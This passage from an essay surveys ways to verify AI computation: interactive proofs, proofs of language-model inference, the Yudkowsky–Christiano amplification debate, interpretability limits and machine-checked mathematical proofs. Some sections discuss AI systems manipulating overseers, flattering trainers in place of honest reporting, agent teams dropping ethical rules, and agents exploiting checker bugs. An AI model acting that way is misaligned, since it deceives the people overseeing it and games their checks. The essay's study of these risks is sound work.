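The third assumption is that honest parties get identical results. This is hard to ensure because networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations affects the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding gives 1. Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums among many processors, and the order can vary. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving what a language model computed, lists the choice of software routine and the number of requests handled together among the things that change the result. A single different token then changes every token after it. Two honest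 parties could therefore end up in a dispute over a rounding error. *Verde* addresses this with RepOps, a software library that makes the arithmetic deterministic.

### Checking a whole layer at once

The verifier can also do without the second party if it can make random choices. The simplest example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of A and B, where all three are thousand-by-thousand matrices. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the verifier picks a random list r of a thousand numbers, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r, which takes three million multiplications. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so this test can check much of it.

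In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for checking the output of a whole circuit. It arranges the gates in layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom. The prover runs the circuit and makes a claim about its output. The protocol turns this into a claim about the layer below, and continues down the layers until it reaches a claim about the input that the verifier can check directly.

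The claims are about polynomials, one for each layer. The polynomial V_i for layer i gives the value of every gate at that gate's label, and it also has values at very many other points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so one wrong gate value changes V_i almost everywhere, and checking a single random point is likely to reveal the error. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so nothing needs rounding.

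For a gate z in layer i, the connection to the next layer is

V_i(z) = Σ [ add(z, u, v) · (V_{i+1}(u) + V_{i+1}(v)) + mult(z, u, v) · V_{i+1}(u) · V_{i+1}(v) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of gates u and v in the layer below. The factor add(z, u, v) is 1 if z is the gate that adds u and v and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Extending these factors to polynomials makes the equation meaningful at other points too. The sum has a term for every pair, which is too many for the verifier to compute, but the verifier can check the sum with an older method called sum-check.

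Sum-check is easiest to see in a small example. Let f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of f at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 5x + 3. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 + 8 = 11, and is satisfied so far.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, for which the formula gives 53. The prover must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 53, and sends f(10, y) = 20 + 13y. The verifier checks that 20 + 33 = 53.
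3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, for which the formula gives 111, and then works out f(10, 7) directly. It is 111.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a different formula in the first step, such as 6x + 3. This matches the true formula only at x = 0, so at x = 10 the prover is committed to 63, which is also false. Each false claim commits the prover to another, and the verifier checks the last one by computing the value itself. With two variables this saves no work, but a sum over m such variables has 2^m terms and takes only m rounds to check.

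In the full protocol, the last step of sum-check requires the values of V_{i+1} at two random points, which the prover supplies. To avoid doubling the number of claims at every layer, the verifier asks for V_{i+1} along the line through the two points, checks that the answer matches both values, and picks one random point on the line to carry down to the next layer. At the bottom, the verifier evaluates the polynomial for the input and compares the result with the last claimed value.

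*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives the verifier's time, up to small factors, as n + d log S for a circuit with n inputs, depth d and size S. Making the circuit a thousand times larger but no deeper adds only about ten to log S. The prover's work was the original bottleneck. It first grew as a polynomial in S, and earlier work had cut it to S log S. Thaler made it proportional to S for circuits with regular wiring, and in his experiments the prover took less than ten times as long as a program that only evaluates the circuit. If the wiring is irregular, the verifier needs a slow preparation phase.

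The dependence on depth limits what the verifier can save. A program that runs for T steps, each needing the one before, makes a circuit about T layers deep, so its verifier saves little. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gets around this for programs that use a polynomial amount of memory and run for up to n^(O(log n)) steps, which is more than any polynomial, while the verifier still needs only polynomial time. The construction again starts by naming intermediate results, in this case the contents of the memory at regular intervals, which divide one long run into many short ones that the verifier can check together.

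Language models get much of this benefit automatically. Generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes through the network, one after the other. But once the tokens are written, the input to every pass is known, so a verifier can check the passes in parallel, with a depth roughly that of a single pass.

Another difficulty is that the weights count as input. Reading a trillion weights would take a verifier about half as many steps as the network takes to produce one token. Practical systems have the prover commit to the weights in advance, so the verifier needs only a fingerprint of them. The guarantee then holds only against provers who can't break the cryptography.

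The original protocol also needs exact arithmetic, because its security depends on how rarely a nonzero polynomial is exactly zero. If numbers are rounded, every check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest prover might shrink an error a little in each round until it falls within the tolerance. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends the protocol to circuits that add and multiply complex numbers approximately. The user chooses the largest acceptable error. The verifier rejects outputs beyond that error with high probability, and always accepts an honest prover whose output is within some smaller error. Neither acceptance nor rejection is guaranteed for outputs in between.

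They set the tolerances backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output stays above the threshold at every layer down to the input. They also keep every random point on the unit circle of the complex plane, where their error bounds apply. The verifier's time still depends on the depth and only the logarithm of the size, and the number of extra digits that guarantee success grows roughly in proportion to the depth.

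This fits how networks run much better than exact arithmetic does. But ReLU units and the choice of the most likely token aren't sums or products, so the circuit would have to approximate them. And when two tokens are almost tied, a guarantee that the scores are nearly right doesn't determine which token scores higher.

### What a proof of inference costs

Cryptographers have spent years trying to find practical ways to prove that inference, the running of a trained model on an input, was done correctly. In principle, a verifier needs to read only three randomly chosen bits of a suitably encoded proof. But *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* reports that early versions of such proofs would have taken thousands of years to generate and check.

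Current systems combine the tools above. The prover commits to the weights and the trace, uses sum-check to link them, and derives the verifier's random choices by hashing its own messages, so anyone can check the proof later without interacting with the prover. Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai and released the code for Sable, compared Sable with two other systems, zkLLM from 2024 and Anthropic's FlashProve from November 2026.

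| System | Weights used per token | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Picoseconds per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253.1 s | 0.48 |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |

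Some of the gain over zkLLM comes from newer hardware, and the three systems don't prove quite the same thing. Still, at half to three quarters of a picosecond per weight per token, a proof for a dense model with a trillion weights would take less than a second of GPU time per token, if memory allowed. This estimate assumes that a single proof covers a long text, and none of the three systems has been tried on a dense model that large.

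Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model in Solberg's exact software, and about 90 times as long as running it in faster software that rounds more freely. Pogorelec (2026) reported an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proofs on ordinary processors are slow even for very small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, using 32 processor threads and only 16 tokens of text.

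Checking a proof takes far less computation than repeating the run. One processor core checks Sable's 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds. Recomputing the run would take about 2.7 × 10^14 operations, or about 45 minutes on one core at a hundred billion operations per second. The proof is large, at 135 megabytes. For 16,384 tokens, Solberg estimated that the trace would contain about 6 × 10^11 numbers, too many for the machine's memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time. The trace is still much shorter than the run, which involves about 10^15 operations, because sum-check covers each matrix multiplication as a whole and the trace leaves out the individual products.

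A faster method gives up some of the certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to the trace and then opens only a sampled path through it, so any error that the path misses goes unnoticed. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the run and 2.4 seconds to check it.

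What these proofs establish depends on the system. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to confirm that a reply came from the promised model and not a cheaper substitute. This doesn't establish whether the reply is right. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most likely one to follow a given text. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, but it reveals enough about the weights that Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are public.

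Both systems also replace the original network with a version that uses whole numbers, because exact proofs need exact arithmetic. For the 32-billion-weight model, Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. Its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof applies to the whole-number version rather than the network people usually run, so a provider who wants the guarantee has to serve that version.

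## The view that the steps lack human meaning

Someone with a valid proof of inference knows that a network carried out every operation correctly. People who take the third view accept that, but they object that this person still doesn't know what any of the operations was for, and so can't tell from the operations whether the answer is right or whether the system deserves trust.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) made this objection to a plan by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano proposed starting with an agent that people already trust, such as a model that imitates a person, and having many copies work together on questions too hard for one. Developers would train a faster model to imitate the whole group, make copies of that model, and repeat. Josh Clymer's ladder of simulated researchers has much the same structure.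 Christiano's replies appear between Yudkowsky's objections.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a group of people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and English rules for handing back certain shapes in response to others. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) quotes his explanation that, without his knowledge, the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions" and the shapes he returns "answers". They would think the room contained a Chinese speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's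 narrow conclusion was that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but doesn't produce real understanding.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the Chinese room. He held that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. The man's ignorance of Chinese then doesn't carry over to the room, and Yudkowsky saw no more reason to expect good intentions to carry over from parts to whole. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's own taste in food has no effect on the order. This point about intentions doesn't depend on whether the room understands Chinese, since it requires only that the output depend on things the man can't see.

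Yudkowsky holds that an agent's good intentions apply to what the agent understands. Suppose good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and may write a different symbol whenever they object to the one the rules prescribe. This permission is useless to them because they can't tell what any symbol contributes to.

The one-time pad, an old method of encryption, shows how little the individual steps of a process can reveal about its meaning. It XORs each bit of a message with the result of a fair coin toss. If one clerk holds the list of coin tosses and another holds the list of XORed bits, each list on its own is perfectly random, whatever the message. Neither clerk can tell whether the message is a dinner invitation or an order to poison someone. A third clerk, who XORs one bit from each list, gets a single bit of the message, which is too little to tell. Yet all three do their work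 correctly, and every local check passes.

### Inventing something without a metaphor

Yudkowsky's main example was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training follows the gradient, which gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the weights change. With a million weights, it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses this information without writing out the table. It needs only the table's product with one direction at a time, and comparing the gradient at two nearby points gives that product.

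The error x² + 3xy + 5y² has the gradient (2x + 3y, 3x + 10y), which is (0, 0) at the point (0, 0) and (5, 13) at (1, 1). The difference, (5, 13), is exactly the product of the Hessian with the direction (1, 1). For more complicated functions, the two points have to be very close together, and one divides the difference by the distance between them. A clerk who knows only arithmetic can do the subtraction without knowing that it has to do with curvature.

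Carrying out the method is therefore easy to divide up, but Yudkowsky asked about inventing it. Each of his agents starts with concrete arithmetic, can learn to understand algebra by the end of a day, and then stops. He asked how any number of them, run in sequence, would arrive at Hessian-free optimization, except by operating an AI that they don't understand.

He chose the example because it has no simple human metaphor. Acceleration helps people understand second derivatives to some extent, but he thought no metaphor would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for somebody without calculus to use it in a design. Even if one existed, he thought such a person would be very unlikely to think of it. Each agent would then be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine".

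Yudkowsky also feared manipulation, which he considered worse than wasted good intentions. A large enough group might amount to a search for the output its members approve of most. If the search were much smarter than the members, he expected it to find outputs that manipulated them.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano called these legitimate difficulties, but said his case had never rested on the premise Yudkowsky attacked, that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment arises because something in the system optimizes for results that nobody wanted. He aimed to build weak agents that do no such optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat the process.

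He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out an unaligned optimization, which would put the plan "back to square one". He thought that whether they could gain capability without doing so depended on how far cognitive work can be broken into parts. He hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed and running experiments on them. Nobody could test the Hessian-free example itself, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected experiments could cover tasks that looked even harder to him.

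This reply shifts the burden of proof to how the parts fit together. In the comments, one critic wrote that if each agent faithfully follows its instructions, its own alignment hardly matters, and everything depends on the strategy for combining the pieces. Finding a safe strategy seemed to the critic just as hard as the original problem. In other words, checking the agents one by one doesn't establish the necessary claim about the whole system.

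In addition to the combination, Christiano wanted what he called informed oversight, in which a smarter system inspects a weaker one's internal workings for harmful side effects. Yudkowsky had explained that something like this is necessary because it is easy to test that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Christiano thought informed oversight was a hard problem in itself, and wrote that if someone convinced him it was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

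Much of the later discussion concerned how small the pieces could be. Another critic was fairly comfortable with 100,000 scientists each working for a week, one after the other, because a week leaves time to absorb what the others have learned and add to it. But the critic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 190 years of working time in total. The critic thought they could do it only as "human transistors" in an AI that none of them understood.

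A defender of the plan answered that people can divide up knowledge as well as work. If a theory places two constraints on the world, one person can handle the first and another the second. The defender saw no special difficulty in calculus, because people can distribute anything they can formalize, and intuition only gets them to the same conclusions faster. But the defender conceded that people who merely manipulate formulas may be unable to tell whether a hypothesis just makes predictions or is itself a process with aims of its own. As a safeguard, the defender proposed looking for those aims. A process that plans to subvert the system has to work out how, and the group could detect this if understanding those plans can also be broken into parts, which is the same unsettled question the original plan depends on.

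The defender also predicted that people would learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors, and that good demonstrations would come within one or two years. When someone asked two years later, the defender said that the demonstrations had not appeared and that progress on easier questions had been reasonable but much slower than hoped.

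### What carries over from parts to wholes

If every line of a trace is correct, so is its output, and the same can hold for work that language models do. A model with an error rate of 1% per step would be expected to fail after about a hundred steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, without a mistake. Each agent had one tiny subtask, and the agents voted on each step. Correct steps produced a correct solution because the system followed a known procedure, in which people who understood the whole puzzle had already specified the one right move for each position.

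Safety has no comparable set of rules. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever all its agents do, and concludes that safety is not compositional. The paper treats a system of agents as a bigger agent that needs its own assessment.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on twelve tasks, with teams of AI agents acting as a consultancy and a software company. The teams met business goals better than single agents did, but followed their ethical rules less well. Transcripts suggested that agents working on narrow sub-problems dropped the whole task's ethical constraints, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

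That resembles Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, except that these agents could presumably have understood the ethical issue if it had been part of their assignment. It is also unclear how good the individual agents were. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several such studies and points out that none established that the agents were each perfectly aligned to begin with.

A whole can also behave better than its parts. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system that gives agents separate roles and limits what each can see, so that some check the work of others. Given an impossible writing task, the system moved over five rounds from attempted fabrication towards refusing and proposing alternatives, although nobody had instructed it to. Ordinary companies work in a similar way. One commenter on the 2018 exchange noted that they achieve more than any employee could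 and go only moderately wrong, because the executives have a fair idea of the whole picture. Nobody in the Chinese Room Bureaucracy has that overview.

### What Alice is thinking

The steps inside a single model can lack meaning in the same way. In 2020 Christiano gave the example of a model that predicts what Alice will say next. To do this well, the model may build a detailed representation of what she is thinking. Its developers can compare the predictions with what Alice says, but they can't get the model to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano called such knowledge inaccessible information.

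His informal definition counts information as accessible if people can check it themselves using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also gives that information. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month. All other information is inaccessible. What a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money the account holder really has may not be. He also paired "Is this argument convincing?" with "Is this argument correct?", and the difference between those two questions is the problem with Yudkowsky's foundation and its essay prize.

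People have knowledge of this kind too. Someone may feel that Alice dislikes them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. Christiano remarked that such a person may have little justification beyond the fact that intuitions like these, built up over a long time, have predicted well so far. Some scientific theories also have only their track record to support them, but those theories are usually very simple. He was more worried about the intuitions, because forming them looks much like training a network.

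In a trace of the Alice model, the information about what Alice is thinking might be spread over thousands of values, with no line that states it. Training the model to state it may not work, because the trainers can reward only what they can assess, which is correct answers to questions they can check and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. A model could do well by honestly putting its representation of Alice into words, or by working out which answer the trainers will like best. The second strategy may be easier to learn because it can use the model's existing skill at predicting people, whereas honest reporting requires extra machinery to turn the representation into words.

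Christiano listed several ways to work on the problem but no solution. Mostly for this reason, he thought it not very plausible that his own approach could be enough by itself. He said the same of debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

Yet the argument assumes that a slightly more complex version of the model could explain Alice's thoughts in meaningful terms. The difficulty is getting that version when a flattering one scores just as well. Trainers would have to find a correct interpretation map and know that it is correct.

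### A chip with every wire known

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system whose workings were already known, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in several home computers and game consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. A simulator could use this wiring diagram to reproduce the state of every transistor and wire while the chip ran a game. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip's activity during ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

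Jonas and Kording had the circuit and a complete trace without noise, and no recording of a brain comes close to that. They also knew what a good explanation looks like, because computer science students learn one. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add register A to register B" (registers are small stores for numbers), decodes it, sends the numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. They wanted to see whether the methods would lead them to this description.

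First they imitated the study of brain damage by fixing one transistor at a time in the "on" position and noting whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of fixing the transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to one more than 3,510.) Each of the 186 transistors in the third row helps to carry out some simple function, such as adding, that one game happened to need before its first frame and the others didn't. A researcher would be wrong to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor, because no transistor on the chip is specific to that game.

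The remaining methods also found patterns. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct connection with it. Average activity in different regions showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Summarizing all the transistors' activity in six components revealed the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it adds two numbers.

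Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data is not enough for understanding. This matters for checkable reasons because experts can have a complete and correct list of a machine's steps and still not know what the machine is doing.

### Looking for adders

The same study suggests what the experts lacked. Jonas and Kording wrote that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. An adder handles one column of a binary sum at a time. It takes two digits and a carry from the previous column, and one common design has five gates. With the digits 1 and 1 and no carry, the trace looks like this:

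| Line | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first digit XOR second digit | 0 |
| 2 | line 1 XOR incoming carry | 0 |
| 3 | first digit AND second digit | 1 |
| 4 | line 1 AND incoming carry | 0 |
| 5 | line 3 OR line 4 | 1 |

A reader who doesn't know what the circuit is for sees five correct operations in the trace. A reader with the same trace and an interpretation map knows that line 2 is the digit to write down and line 5 is the digit to carry, so they can see that the trace represents one plus one equals two and can say whether that is right.

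The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected to the comparison with brains. Wanjek reports in *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* that he said engineers reverse-engineer chips very well with a logic analyzer, an instrument for digital signals that would be useless on a brain. This is a fair defence of neuroscience, but it also implies that the chip was already intelligible to people with suitable tools.

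Hardware engineers face this problem regularly, for instance when they examine a chip for hidden changes. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which presents software for this work, explains that the task is drastically harder because a flat list of gates lacks descriptive labels, module boundaries and module hierarchy. Programs can recover some of this information. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) describes one that learns to assign gates to adders, multipliers and other units, with accuracy above 80%.

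The method in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) starts from carry chains, the parts of a circuit that pass carries from one column to the next. It found the arithmetic unit of a simple 8-bit processor. Across its test circuits, an average of 54% of the elements belonged to modules built around carry chains, but the method recognized only 29% of those modules as known operations. It did poorly on two other processors because it had drawn the module boundaries in the wrong places. With the right boundaries, it could identify what the arithmetic unit did.

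Where these programs succeed, it is because engineers know which modules to expect. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy of modules. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the worry to AI, arguing that common ways of studying trained networks repeat the failure with the 6502 because they map correlations in systems whose internal roles nobody specified.

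A little evidence comes from circuits that no person laid out. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a processor that an automatic procedure generated from examples of inputs and outputs alone. The researchers could identify a control unit and an arithmetic unit in it, and inside those an instruction decoder and other familiar parts. So recognizable structure can appear without anyone putting it there. However, the structure may have come from the task, because people had designed the instructions the processor had to obey with such units in mind, whereas essay grading has no such specification.

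Yudkowsky's argument and the microprocessor study make a strong case that correct steps alone don't provide understanding. Neither gives much reason to think that a meaningful account can't be found, since the chip that the standard methods failed to explain has one that undergraduates learn. But the chip's engineers had that account before they designed its circuits, and the people who train a network start with nothing like it.

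## The view that checked steps need not be understood

Some people think a person needs only to understand the final claim and have good grounds for trusting whatever checked the steps, even if the steps themselves mean nothing to anyone. The best case for this view comes from mathematics, where people have relied for fifty years on proofs that nobody has read in full.

In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". A program can check a use of this rule just by comparing strings of symbols, whatever A is about. The check is local, like the checks on a trace, but the last line of a proof can cover infinitely many cases.

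### Proofs that nobody can survey

The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and showed, largely by hand, that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that it couldn't contain any, because each arrangement can be replaced with a smaller one, and a four-colouring of the resulting map can be extended to the original. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could follow it line by line.

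Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians couldn't accept this without changing what they meant by a proof. He held that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and confirm it. Here a crucial step rested on a report that a machine had run and given the expected answer, which is the kind of evidence an experiment provides. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revered a genius called Simon so much that they came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He granted that people have much better evidence for the reliability of computers than the Martians had for Simon's, but it is still evidence about the world rather than reasoning.

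Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what a proof is. If computers offer another reliable way to check, using them changes mathematicians' methods but not their concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that a long calculation by hand also rests on the empirical belief that whoever did it made no mistakes.

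Tymoczko seems right that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on facts about machines, but later work reduced how much they have to take on trust. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in a proof checker called Coq. His proof is no more surveyable than the original, but readers can now rely on a general checker tested on many other proofs instead of programs written for this one theorem.

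The proofs also grew. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that it is possible to colour the numbers from 1 to n red and blue, with no triple all one colour, when n is at most 7,824 but not when it is larger. They gave each number a variable, with 1 for red and 0 for blue, and each triple two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are "3 or 4 or 5" and "not-3 or not-4 or not-5". The proof adds clauses, none of which can turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one, until it reaches an empty clause that no colouring satisfies. It took two days on 800 processor cores and filled about 200 terabytes, far less than a list of the roughly 10^2,355 possible colourings would fill.

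A person can read any of these clauses, since most of them rule out some combination of colours. But nobody would learn from reading them why the limit is 7,825. Heule and Kullmann later called truths "alien" if their only proofs are of this kind.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, with no paper for people to read.

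Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Alpöge, the first theorem in one of them began by noting that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. A person can judge a step like that very easily, but 250,000 pages of such steps would still be useless to a reader.

A day after the release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about how much a Lean check is worth when an AI wrote the code.

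1. Is the formal statement the right one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof, accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

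The third question matters because an AI could prove a statement that resembles the target but isn't the same. To answer the fourth, the communities ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that hidden code in the original files couldn't interfere. All this took little time compared with reading the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker got through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

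Small checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people discovered several faults in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a fault instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, although Breitner hadn't seen one try this without being told to. His answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of several separately written programs that accepted the Riemann proof, so anyone who still doubts the result has to suppose that the statement is wrong or that all of these programs failed on the same file.

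Mathematicians had certified far more of the proof than they understood. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results of that day by how "digested" they were and put this one last. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Alpöge acknowledged that parts of the argument were outside his expertise.

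People did recover some of the meaning quickly, starting from the end of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into fourteen components and summarizes it in three sentences. The first stage gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would violate this bound. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2. The last two stages are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound.

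A 265-page guide by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is a similar case. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality in the style of classical number theory, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The formal proof is complete but mostly unread, and the readable guide still lacks the hard parts. A mathematician can still follow how the theorem depends on the inequality and leave the inequality to the checkers, so people can judge part of a proof themselves without making it any less certain.

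A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version that Alpöge's proof also covers. Masullo had written the draft without AI, and according to Torres, an expert had already spent months going through it. About eight hours later, Vakil posted an update mentioning problems that readers had found with the help of AI models.

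### The same theorem in 76,000 lines

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorem statements are identical to the originals and that all six checkers he ran accepted the compact edition. The line counts below come mostly from Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, and exclude comments in the two new editions.

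| Version | Lines of code | Files | Help for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | 175,187 | comments in a single file |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 801 | clearer structure, documentation and guides |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 792 | some comments, but written to be short |

Sernau's group had to restructure the proof to make the compact edition about 220 times shorter than the original. Jay reports that volunteers had already tried deleting all the code that the final theorems didn't use, but this saved at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest builds the tools it needs, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked.

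It took them five days. The length of the first proof found is therefore very weak evidence of how long a proof has to be. The original showed only that 17 million lines were enough. Anyone who thinks size is the obstacle needs a lower bound, like those for parity at a fixed depth, and a large file doesn't provide one.

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, even without its comments. Sernau's group had reason to write both because a shorter argument isn't always clearer. Packing more into each line can shorten an argument, while spelling out structure that a checker doesn't need can make it easier to follow. Cutting 17 million lines to 300,000 probably helped readers. Cutting those to 76,000 may well have made the argument harder to follow, and neither cut made the theorem more or less certain.

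Jay suggests that a readable argument of under 1,300 pages is now feasible. This assumes that the compact code would expand into prose at the same rate as the original, about 59 lines of code per page. Dense code probably needs more explanation per line, so the argument could be much longer. People could accept the result without waiting for those pages. Rubinstein's guide predates the compact edition, for which he reports checks but no new explanation.

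### What the Fields medallists objected to

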